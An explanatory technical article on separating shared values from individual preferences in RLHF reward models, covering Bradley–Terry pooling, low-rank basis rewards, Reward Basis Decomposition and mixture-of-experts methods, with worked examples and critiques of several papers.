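# Separating shared values from individual preferences inside one trained model

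## What does it mean to separate shared values from individual preferences?

Developers train chat assistants partly on human judgments. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and after many thousands of such choices the model produces more answers of the kind that people pick. Nearly all raters agree when, for example, one answer gets the arithmetic wrong. They often disagree about length, since one person wants two lines where another wants a page, and their disagreements on religion or politics can involve much more than taste.

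Several training methods try to store what people agree on in a shared component of the model, which is the same for every user, and their differences in personal components, which vary by user or group. Ordinary training does not make this split.

### From comparisons to behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues describe it in three steps in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good example answers. The developer then uses raters' comparisons of answers to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Finally, the developer trains the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce answers that score highly.

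Raters compare answers because writing ideal ones is slow and expensive. People are also often better at choosing between two answers than at composing one, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in their survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. But a choice is not a score, and something has to link the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer to another a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

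$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 point makes it about 73%, and a lead of 2.5 points about 92%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the answer the rater picked and $y^-$ is the one they rejected.

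The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 points to both leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show how much more a person likes one answer than the other, but not whether they find either acceptable.

In the last step the reward model stays frozen and the policy $\pi$ changes so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

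The first term is the expected reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the fine-tuned model that the process started with, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy's answer probabilities directly from the comparisons. It makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so what follows applies to it too.

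### One reward for people who disagree

All of this assumes one $r$ for everyone. Suppose one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how pooling their preferences fails. The two signals cancel, so the reward model scores both answers about the same and neither user gets what they wanted.

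When the groups differ in size, the larger one prevails. Chakraborty and colleagues work out exactly how. Let group $u$ make up a share $\eta(u)$ of the raters and let $p_u$ be the probability that a member of it prefers the first answer. The single model that best fits the pooled data then predicts

$$p = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$$

which is the groups' preferences averaged by head count. Nobody chose this as a fair way of settling disagreements. It falls out of the loss function.

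The distance between the pooled reward's parameters and those of group $u$'s own reward is provably at least $\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))/4D$, where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $D$ caps the size of the numerical features that describe an answer. This bound is larger for small groups with unusual preferences. It holds even with unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons from the same population doesn't lower it. A second bound of the same form applies to the trained policy.

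The paper's example uses film reviews from IMDb. Most of the simulated raters prefer positive reviews and hardly care about length, while a minority prefer short reviews and hardly care about tone. A model trained on a single reward pooled from both groups wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

 

The two wishes are compatible, so a short, positive review would have pleased everyone. The pooled reward still lost half of what people asked for.

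### A shared part plus a personal part

The obvious repair is to give each person a reward of their own, built from two pieces:

$$r_u(x,y) = s(x,y) + d_u(x,y)$$

The term $s$ is the same for everyone, and $d_u$ is person $u$'s departure from it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) makes this split explicit by representing a person's tastes as a short list of weights, $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, where $\bar{w}$ is common to the population and $\delta_u$ is specific to the person. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one reward for the whole population, and comparing its accuracy with the full model's measures how much the personal terms add.

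A developer can store shared values and individual preferences separately in one of three ways. With component weights, all users share a small set of scoring functions, called basis rewards, and each user weights them differently. With a mixture of experts, several sub-models each produce an output, and a gate sets how much each output counts for a given input. With adapters, the policy stays frozen, and each user or group gets a small set of added weights that changes the policy's behaviour.

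### Four meanings of "shared"

The additive formula doesn't specify what $s$ represents, and people use "shared" to mean at least four different things. A small example shows how these meanings differ. Three groups make up 60%, 25% and 15% of a population. They score answer A at +3, −2 and −2 respectively, and they all score answer B at +0.5. Assume that the scores are on a common scale and that a group accepts any answer it scores above zero.

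| Meaning of "shared" | Answer A | Answer B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Majority view | 60% prefer it | 40% prefer it | A |
| What every group accepts | 40% reject it | Every group accepts it | B |
| Best for the worst-off group | Lowest score −2 | Lowest score +0.5 | B |

The average for A is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.25 \times (-2) + 0.15 \times (-2) = 1.0$, twice the average for B, but 40% of people would rather not have A.

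The average and the majority view agree here only because of the particular scores. If the first group scored A at +1 instead of +3, the average would drop to −0.2, below B, although 60% would still prefer A. Universal acceptance and the worst-off rule can also disagree. If every available answer offends somebody, no answer passes the acceptance test, but the worst-off rule still selects the least bad one.

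"Consensus" properly means the third of these rows, acceptance by all or nearly all relevant groups. Under this definition, a group of 1% can block an answer as effectively as a group of 25%, so the result depends heavily on which groups count as relevant. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this kind of choice is unavoidable because a system can only be aligned to a sufficient degree, for particular people, and with some drawback. On that view, a person or institution has to decide which groups are relevant, because no training method can discover this.

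The additive formula can split the rewards in this example in more than one way. If $s$ is the population average, A's shared score is 1.0 and its personal parts are +2, −3 and −3. If $s$ is the worst-off group's score, A's shared score is −2 and its personal parts are +5, 0 and 0. B's shared score is 0.5 in both cases. Both splits give every group the same total rewards and predict the same choices, but A ranks above B on the first shared score and below B on the second.

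Ordinary pooled training produces a reward close to the average, but not equal to it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a member of the first group picks A about 92% of the time and a member of the other two about 8% of the time, so A wins about 58% of comparisons in the pooled data. A single reward fitted to that figure gives A a lead of 0.34, while the true average lead is 0.5. The lead shrinks because pooling averages choice probabilities, which compresses strong preferences. Pooling also gives more weight to people who rate more. Eldagla and colleagues note that users contribute to their own pooled objective in proportion to their data, so "population" is a slightly loose term for what $\bar{w}$ describes.

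A developer who wants the worst-off rule has to build it into training. Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward model for each group and then train the policy to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest, an idea they take from the egalitarian rule in Amartya Sen's work on social choice. But a small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model is poor. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority needed a share of about 20%, more than the 15% in the example, before its results came near the majority's.

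### Why developers want the split

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that although groups differ, their choices often reflect common values, so a model can learn the shared part from everyone's data and use each group's own data only to learn how that group differs. Small groups then benefit from the data of large ones.

The other motive is control. Developers want a fixed core of conduct with room for individual taste around it, and their published rules already have this shape. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a fairly small set of hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Users may change tone, depth and format, among other things. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes a commitment that personalization in the company's own products should never override any principle above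 the "guideline" level, the level that contains rules of style.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It also dropped most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

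Anthropic's rules for its Claude models have a similar structure, with a few hard constraints that nobody can lift and default behaviours that the businesses deploying the model may change. For the core, Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude’s Constitution* that where full neutrality is not possible, they aim for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with", a standard much closer to acceptance than to an average.

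People wrote these documents, and a written rule does not show where in a network's weights the corresponding behaviour sits. OpenAI calls its Spec an interface, not an implementation. The methods that split a reward model or a policy are more ambitious, because they are meant to learn the shared core from raters' choices and keep it in a separate component. If that worked, a developer could inspect the shared component once, freeze it, and let the personal components vary without re-examining basic conduct.

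Whether the separation works depends on whether the shared component is a consensus, meaning that every relevant group accepts what it rewards, or merely an average. The additive formula doesn't determine which it is, and the usual training objective tends to produce an average.

The personal component may be only noise. Any method that fits a personal term will find one, because people misread answers, change their minds and click carelessly, and a flexible enough model will treat each slip as a preference. There is also little data per person. Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user in PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted their personal terms to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a larger collection from five countries, the terms did not reliably improve predictions of choices the model had not seen.

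## How do weighted sums of reward components separate people?

Component weights let two people reach different verdicts from the same scores. Suppose one basis reward, or scale, measures detail and another measures warmth. Two users get the same pair of scores for the same answer, but one user's total depends mostly on detail and the other's mostly on warmth. In symbols,

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

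where $\phi_k$ is one of the $K$ basis rewards and $w_{u,k}$ is its weight for user $u$.

Weighted sums of shared reward components take far fewer numbers than a separate model for each person. A reward model usually turns the prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of that list. With 4,096 numbers in the embedding, a common size, separate rewards for 1,000 people would need about 4.1 million weights. Eight shared basis rewards need 32,768 weights, and each person adds only eight more, which makes 40,768 in all. Having only eight weights per person also means that a few dozen comparisons can be enough to estimate them usefully, though they would be far too few to estimate 4,096.

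### Scales that developers choose in advance

The older approach is to name the scales beforehand. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 scales that include helpfulness, correctness, honesty and verbosity. The training data consists of ratings, which carry more information than comparisons. If one pair of answers scores 1 and 5 and another pair scores 2 and 3, a comparison records only that the second answer won in each pair.

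The ratings come from eight existing datasets and are first rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer that got 4 out of 4 for correctness and 1 out of 4 for verbosity has the targets 1 and 0.25. A linear layer on top of a frozen language model then learns to predict the ratings by minimising the squared error. Most answers have ratings on only a few of the 19 scales, so the loss excludes the missing ones.

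A second stage combines the scales into one score. A small neural network, the gate, maps the prompt's embedding to 19 nonnegative weights that add up to one. It learns these weights from ordinary comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. For example, safety should count heavily for prompts likely to elicit dangerous answers and hardly at all for maths problems.

Most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity, and a sum with no negative weights can't cancel a bias its components share. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score, choosing the multiple so that the rank correlation with verbosity became zero on a reference dataset.

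ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The single-score model that supplied its language model scored 83.6. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured how deep in the network the score gap between two answers reaches half its final size. In a single-score model, this happened about 90% of the way through the network for every quality tested. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier and varied much more from pair to pair. Nadaf plausibly attributes the variation to the gate, but a comparison of two models can't rule out other causes.

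ArmoRM, however, can't separate people, because its weights depend on the prompt and not on the user. Two people who ask the same question get the same reward for the same response. The scales are shared only in the sense that the dataset builders picked them, and GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the ratings in one of the largest datasets.

### Learning the scales from people's choices

If nobody specifies the scales, a model has to learn them from the comparisons. Film recommendation systems faced a similar problem, since each viewer rates only a few films and the system has to predict the other ratings. The full set of ratings forms a table with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. If tastes vary in only a few ways, this table is approximately the product of two much smaller tables, one with each viewer's weights on a few hidden scales and the other with each film's scores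 on those scales.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapted this idea to reward models (the name is short for low-rank reward modeling). In a chat system an "item" is a prompt together with an answer, and there are far too many possible texts to give each one a column. LoRe therefore computes the hidden scores from the embedding $e(x,y)$:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

Each of the $K$ columns of the matrix $V$ is a direction in embedding space, and an answer scores highly on a basis reward when its embedding points in that direction. Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. Training adjusts $V$ and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and averages each user's loss before adding up the users, so a person with 200 comparisons counts no more than a person with 10. For a new user, $V$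 stays frozen and only the $K$ weights change. (Eldagla and colleagues dispute LoRe's published accuracies because of a formatting error in the released code.)

Reward components separate people better when training records who made each choice. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested this with artificial raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled choices and then refitted only its last layer to each new rater. This did no better than leaving the model alone. When they instead learned 32 basis rewards from choices labelled by rater, 10 comparisons from a new rater were enough to predict about 70% of that rater's choices. Pooling had apparently removed the properties on which the raters disagreed,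 so reweighting could not recover them. Real people's tastes are probably less evenly opposed than those of artificial raters, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

The same paper has a result about whom to ask. With $m$ raters who each make $n$ comparisons, the bound on the gap between training error and true error shrinks roughly like

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

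where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies for a single rater and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from one rater to another. More comparisons from the same raters reduce only the first term. For a budget of 10,000 comparisons the bound is lowest with one comparison from each of 10,000 raters. That is good advice for learning the basis rewards but useless for learning anyone's weights, since one comparison says almost nothing about a person.

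The number of basis rewards also needs a limit. Barreto and colleagues point out that with too many, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, and the basis rewards then no longer capture anything the raters share.

### Finding a new user's weights with few questions

Fitting scales and weights together is difficult because the prediction depends on their product. This gives the loss many local minima, so different random starts can end in different places. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called PReF, which starts from the table of choices. Each row is a user, each column is a pair of answers, and each entry is 1 if the user picked the first answer and 0 if not. A singular value decomposition, which approximates the table by a few underlying patterns, supplies rough starting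 values for the scales and the weights. Training then refines them with the Bradley–Terry likelihood and a penalty on large weights. The penalty is necessary because doubling every weight and halving every basis reward would leave all predictions unchanged.

PReF puts no restriction on the sign of a weight. Once training has fixed the basis rewards, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, which has no local minima to get stuck in. What remains is the choice of questions. PReF keeps track of what past answers have shown in a matrix

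$$H = \sum_s \sigma'\big(w^\top \phi_s\big)\,\phi_s\phi_s^\top + \beta I$$

where $\phi_s$ is the difference in basis rewards between the two answers in comparison $s$, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is largest, at 0.25, when the model considers the choice a toss-up, so those comparisons are the most informative. The constant $\beta$ comes from the penalty.

Suppose there are two basis rewards, detail and warmth, and $\beta = 1$. A user has judged five pairs of answers that differed by one point in detail and not at all in warmth, and for each pair the model gave both answers a 50% chance of being preferred. The diagonal entries of $H$ are then 2.25 for detail and 1 for warmth. The next pair should differ only in warmth, because warmth has the smaller entry. PReF finds this direction by linear algebra and has a language model generate two answers that lie on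 opposite sides of it. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, and they estimate that a new user needs to answer 10 to 20.

The table of choices requires several users to judge the same pairs, which existing datasets rarely provide. In PRISM, participants held their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate users and supply 50 judgments per prompt. Basis rewards learned from such data partly reflect how a language model simulates people.

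### Principal components without identities

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives reward components from about 550,000 comparisons, some made by people and some by GPT models, with no record of who made each one. For each comparison, it subtracts the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these differences vary most, each at right angles to the others. An embedding of 4,096 numbers yields 4,096 directions, and the paper uses the first 100 as basis rewards.

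To fit a new preference, the method measures each direction's loss when it alone predicts a handful of example choices, then weights the direction in proportion to $e^{-\text{loss}}$. A direction with a loss of 0.5 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.9. Luo and colleagues note that both each direction and its reverse need to be considered, because principal components have no natural sign.

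Their theoretical argument for the method has a flaw. They approximate the best preference direction $w$ by a solution of

$$\Sigma w = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\,w$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences and $\lambda$ is a positive penalty. Principal components solve an equation of this form, but only with a positive multiplier on the right (or zero). Luo and colleagues leave $c$ as an unspecified constant. It is in fact the slope of $1-\sigma(z)$ at zero, which is $-1/4$, so the multiplier is negative and the only solution is $w = 0$.

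The derivation centres the data by subtracting the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. This is a problem because it discards the clearest evidence of what the raters had in common. By contrast, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit that starts from zero moves first towards that average, because it is the direction in which chosen answers beat rejected ones overall.

The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments, which gave mixed results. In one test, each method was given five examples of a quality, such as humour or scientific rigour, and was judged on answers with that quality. With a small base model, a single reward was right 71% of the time and principal components 90%, but 100 random directions reached 85%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to choose among. With a larger model, the principal components contributed more, as the better of two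 sets of random directions accounted for only about a third of the gain. These results concern qualities of text, not differences between people.

Luo and colleagues found that the first component had the highest average accuracy across the test categories. Sun and van der Schaar go further and describe it as aligned with the majority's preference. Without the raters' identities, nobody can check whether most of them agree with it.

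### Keeping track of uncertainty

All of these methods give each user a single set of weights, no matter how little data it is based on. In the PRISM dataset, Lee and colleagues found two users with consistent tastes, one with 19 comparisons and the other with only 3. A single set of weights would look equally trustworthy for both users. Their method, variational reward factorization, instead represents each user as a probability distribution.

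A neural network turns every comparison into a Gaussian (a bell curve) in a space that all users share. The centre $\mu_i$ says what comparison $i$ suggests about the user's taste, and the width $\sigma_i$ says how vague the suggestion is. The method then combines a user's Gaussians into one:

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

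A comparison half as wide as another counts four times as much. Each basis reward also has a Gaussian in the same space, and a user gives more weight to basis rewards whose Gaussians are closer to their own. As in LoRe, these weights are non-negative and add up to one. During training, one extra term pushes the basis rewards apart, and another pulls users towards the regions around them, so the estimate for someone with little data draws on data from the rest of the population.

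The uncertainty also changes the predictions. Let $\mu_\Delta$ be the weighted average of the gaps between two answers on the basis rewards, and $\sigma_\Delta^2$ their weighted variance. The probability that the user picks the first answer is then

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right)$$

Suppose a user weights two basis rewards equally, and the first answer leads by 3 on one and trails by 1 on the other. The average gap is 1 and the variance is 4, so the predicted probability that the user prefers the first answer is 65%. If another user puts all their weight on one basis reward, where the first answer leads by 1, the average gap is the same but the variance is zero, and the prediction is 73%. When a user's criteria conflict, the prediction moves closer to 50%.

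The combined width depends on how many comparisons there are and how vague each one is, but fails to account for contradictions between them. A user who favours formal answers in half of their comparisons and casual ones in the other half can end up with as narrow a Gaussian as someone who always favours formal ones. The weights can still reflect part of the contradiction, because a centre between two basis rewards spreads the weight over both, which increases the variance $\sigma_\Delta^2$.

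The method also finds a new user's weights quickly, in a single pass through the network. This took 0.6 milliseconds in Lee and colleagues' test, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights by gradient descent.

### Giving the population its own weights

LoRe, PReF and variational reward factorization have no term for what the population as a whole wants. If everybody dislikes rudeness, this appears only as a resemblance among thousands of separate weight vectors. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, come closer to an explicit shared term. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives every user the same starting weights $w_0$ and then takes one or a few steps of gradient descent on that user's own comparisons:

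$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_u(w_0)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the loss on user $u$'s comparisons and $\alpha$ is the step size. The personal part is the step away from $w_0$. $w_0$ is trained so that the adjusted weights predict other choices by the same user, and users with the highest losses count more in training. The shared part is therefore a good starting point for adjustment, but not necessarily a good description of the population.

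Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, has one. It keeps LoRe's matrix of directions $V$ and applies the split $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$ to the weights, which gives every reward a population part and a personal part:

$$r_u(x,y) = \underbrace{e(x,y)^\top V\bar{w}}_{\text{population}} \;+\; \underbrace{e(x,y)^\top V\delta_u}_{\text{personal}}$$

Write $\Delta$ for the embedding of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}_u$ for user $u$'s comparisons, $|\mathcal{D}|$ for the number of comparisons altogether and $N$ for the number of users. Training minimises

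$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_u \sum_{\Delta \in \mathcal{D}_u} \log\sigma\big(\Delta^\top V(\bar{w}+\delta_u)\big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{pop}}\|V\bar{w}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_\delta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_u \|V\delta_u\|^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss over everyone's comparisons. The second penalizes a large population reward, and the third penalizes large personal departures from it. Both penalties apply to the directions in embedding space, $V\bar{w}$ and $V\delta_u$, rather than to the weights, so shrinking the weights and enlarging $V$ to compensate doesn't reduce them. Eldagla and colleagues chose the penalty strengths by accuracy on held-out data, which gave $\lambda_{\text{pop}} = 0.01$ and $\lambda_\delta = 10$ with eight directions.

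The penalties limit overfitting and also determine how the total divides between $\bar{w}$ and the personal terms, which people's choices alone don't fix. At the optimum, the average personal direction equals $\lambda_{\text{pop}}/\lambda_\delta$ times the population direction. This ratio is one thousandth with the values above, so the personal terms nearly cancel out across users, and the population reward is almost exactly the mean of the individual rewards.

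For a new user, $V$ and $\bar{w}$ stay frozen and only $\delta_u$ changes. If the user has made no comparisons, the penalty keeps $\delta_u$ at zero, so the user gets the population's reward, which is a sensible default.

Suppose a model has two basis rewards, detail and warmth, with population weights $\bar{w} = (0.8, 0.2)$. One user differs from these by $\delta = (-0.5, 0.6)$, so their weights are $(0.3, 0.8)$. The first of two answers scores one point higher on detail and one point lower on warmth than the second, a difference of $(1, -1)$.

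| | Weights | Reward difference | Chance of preferring the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.65 |
| This user | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | 0.38 |

The user reverses the population's preference even though they like both detail and warmth. They only care more about warmth. (The labels are for illustration, since the directions that training finds come without names.)

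### What a negative weight allows

Now suppose the two answers are equally warm and the first is one point more detailed. If a user's weight on detail is zero or more, the predicted probability that they pick the first answer is at least 50%. A user who dislikes detail, with weights $(-0.3, 0.8)$, picks it 43% of the time, while the population, whose weight on detail is 0.8, picks it 69% of the time. A single basis reward for detail can represent both preferences only if the weights are signed.

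LoRe can represent the same disagreement if it happens to learn two opposite basis rewards during training, one for detail and one for brevity. In a synthetic test by Eldagla and colleagues, their signed model used one direction to predict 89% of the choices of artificial users with preset tastes. LoRe needed two directions to match it. With only one, LoRe gives every user the same reward because its weights must add up to one.

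If the weights are non-negative and add up to one, a user's reward gap between two answers is a weighted average of the gaps on the basis rewards. So when every basis reward favours the same answer, the model predicts that every user will favour it, whatever their weights, even if some people prefer the other.

A developer may want to require non-negative weights for some reward components. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made basis rewards for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. With signed weights, a user's comparisons could push the safety weight below zero, and the model would then reward unsafe answers for that user. Non-negative weights prevent this, although a weight of zero still removes safety from that user's reward.

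Signed weights can also go wrong by accident. With one direction, a user whose total weight is negative gets the population's reward with its sign flipped, so the model reverses all its choices for that person. Eldagla and colleagues saw this in 13 of 1,000 fits to users of Community Alignment, too few to affect the average accuracy. It would be a serious failure for an affected user, and a few careless clicks might cause it.

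### Shared scales and shared judgments

The methods differ most in what they hold constant across users.

| Method | Source of the scales | Weights | The same for every user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Ratings on 19 named qualities | Non-negative, sum to one, set by the prompt | The whole reward |
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | Choices with identities | Any sign | The scales |
| LoRe | Choices with identities | Non-negative, sum to one | The scales |
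| PReF | Choices with identities, on overlapping pairs | Any sign | The scales |
| Principal components | Choices without identities | Non-negative, sum to one | The scales |
| Variational reward factorization | Choices with identities | Non-negative, sum to one | The scales and their positions in the taste space |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Choices with identities | Any sign | The scales and the starting weights |
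| Reward Basis Decomposition | Choices with identities | Any sign | The scales and the population weights |

People can share a scale without sharing a value. The same formality scale applies to a user who loves formal answers and to one who can't stand them, and it may be in the model precisely because people disagree about formality. Without weights, a set of scales can't rank two answers unless one scores higher on every scale, and if weights can be negative, even that isn't enough. Inspecting the shared part of LoRe or PReF therefore shows which scales the model uses to compare answers, but reveals little about which answers people agree on.

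Reward Basis Decomposition contains a shared judgment, since $V\bar{w}$ can rank any two answers by itself. But the method's penalties make that judgment an average of the users' rewards rather than a consensus.

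## How do mixtures of experts divide a population?

Weighted sums place everybody on the same scales, whereas a mixture of experts assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own complete reward. One group might want long answers with every caveat, and another might want a quick answer and a joke. The training data doesn't label raters by group, so training has to estimate the groups' rewards and their shares of the population at the same time.

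### Several rewards and a gate

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, treat each choice as coming from one of $K$ groups:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

Each $r_k$ is an expert, in this case a single linear layer on top of a frozen reward model. The gate $g$, like ArmoRM's, turns the prompt into one weight per expert. The weight $g_k(x)$ stands for the chance that a rater judging answers to prompt $x$ belongs to group $k$.

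MiCRo averages choice probabilities, while ArmoRM averages scores. Suppose two experts have equal weight, and the first answer leads by 4 points for one expert and trails by 1 for the other. Averaging the scores gives a lead of 1.5, which would give the first answer an 82% chance of being chosen. Averaging the two experts' probabilities, 98% and 27%, gives 63%. An intense preference therefore counts for little more than a clear one in MiCRo.

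Averaging probabilities also helps the experts stay different, because one rater's choice doesn't pull every expert toward it. Suppose one expert gives a recorded choice a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%. If they trained separately, the second would get a correction nine times as strong as the first. In MiCRo, with equal gate weights, the two corrections are the same size, and an expert that gave the choice a 1% chance would hardly change.

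Mixtures tend to collapse, because the gate sends more data to whichever expert does slightly better early on and the others never learn much. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

$$0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x_i)\log g_k(x_i)$$

The penalty is lowest when the gate gives every expert the same weight. With five experts, an even gate lowers the loss by 0.80 compared with a gate that always picks one expert. Guessing every choice at random adds only 0.69 to the loss, so a model that always picked one expert would do worse, even with perfect predictions, than one that split its weights evenly and guessed. The penalty keeps the gate from relying on a single expert for the whole dataset, but it also makes the gate less likely to strongly favor one expert on any particular prompt.

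After this stage the experts exist, but nothing connects them with what a particular user wants. Shen and colleagues then freeze the experts and retrain the gate on 50 comparisons for each attribute, such as clarity or humour. They place a description of what the user wants before the prompt, for example clear and easy-to-follow instructions. For each comparison they compute target weights with the Hedge algorithm, a standard rule that shifts weight towards the experts that predict best:

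$$\omega_k = \frac{g_k\, e^{-\ell_k/\tau}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-\ell_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\ell_k$ is expert $k$'s loss on the comparison and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights shift. The gate learns to predict these targets from the description and the prompt. The paper sets $\tau$ to 0.001 or less, which makes the targets nearly all-or-nothing. If one expert gives the user's choice a 60% probability and another gives it 59%, the first gets almost all the weight.

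### What MiCRo gained

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on two datasets. In HelpSteer2, from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), raters scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. MiCRo turns each attribute's scores into comparisons, so the same pair of answers can appear with opposite labels if one is more correct and the other is wordier. The other dataset, RPR, comes from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). It pairs every preference with another criterion that reverses it.

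MiCRo correctly predicted 78.3% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons, against 76.3% for a single reward model. The gap was much larger on RPR, 82.2% against 65.9%, but there the single reward model was trained on labels that contradict one another by design. When both models were trained on a large collection of ordinary comparisons instead, the single reward model reached 80.0% on the RPR test and MiCRo 81.1%. Most of MiCRo's gain on RPR therefore comes from the harm that contradictory labels do to a single reward model, since using several experts improves much less on a single model trained on ordinary data.

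### An error that no model size removes

Shen and colleagues also prove that the single reward's loss has a floor that no increase in model size can lower. One part of the floor comes from the randomness in each group's own choices. The other part grows with the distance between the groups' choice probabilities and with the share of the smallest group.

Suppose two groups of equal size pick the first answer 90% and 10% of the time. The best single prediction is 50%, which is 40 percentage points off for both groups and has a loss of 0.69. A model given each rater's group would reduce the loss to 0.33. The theorem's method guarantees that at least 0.32 of this 0.37 difference is unavoidable with a single prediction.

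The published bound needs a small repair before it gives this figure. It averages each group's choice probability over pairs of answers before comparing the groups. Because both answers in a pair come independently from the same policy, this average is exactly 50% for every group by symmetry, so the term meant to measure disagreement is always zero. The proof also works for each pair separately, without the averaging, and the bound then measures disagreement.

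The only fact the proof uses about the single reward is that its prediction doesn't depend on who is choosing. This is also true of a mixture whose gate takes only the prompt as input, so MiCRo's first stage has the same error floor. Information about the rater helps reduce this part of the error, but adding experts doesn't.

A mixture can represent patterns that a single reward can't. If three equal groups rank three answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No single set of scores can produce this cycle, but three experts with equal weights can. However, these experts and weights can't be used to identify which ranking a given person holds.

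### A gate that reads the person

As with ArmoRM, a gate that reads only the prompt can separate topics, such as medical questions and requests for poems, but not people.

MiCRo's second stage avoids this problem only to the extent that the description added to the gate's input specifies what the user wants. Shen and colleagues suggest that the description could also include demographic details or past interactions. In their tests, it contained a stated criterion for the answer but no information about the user.

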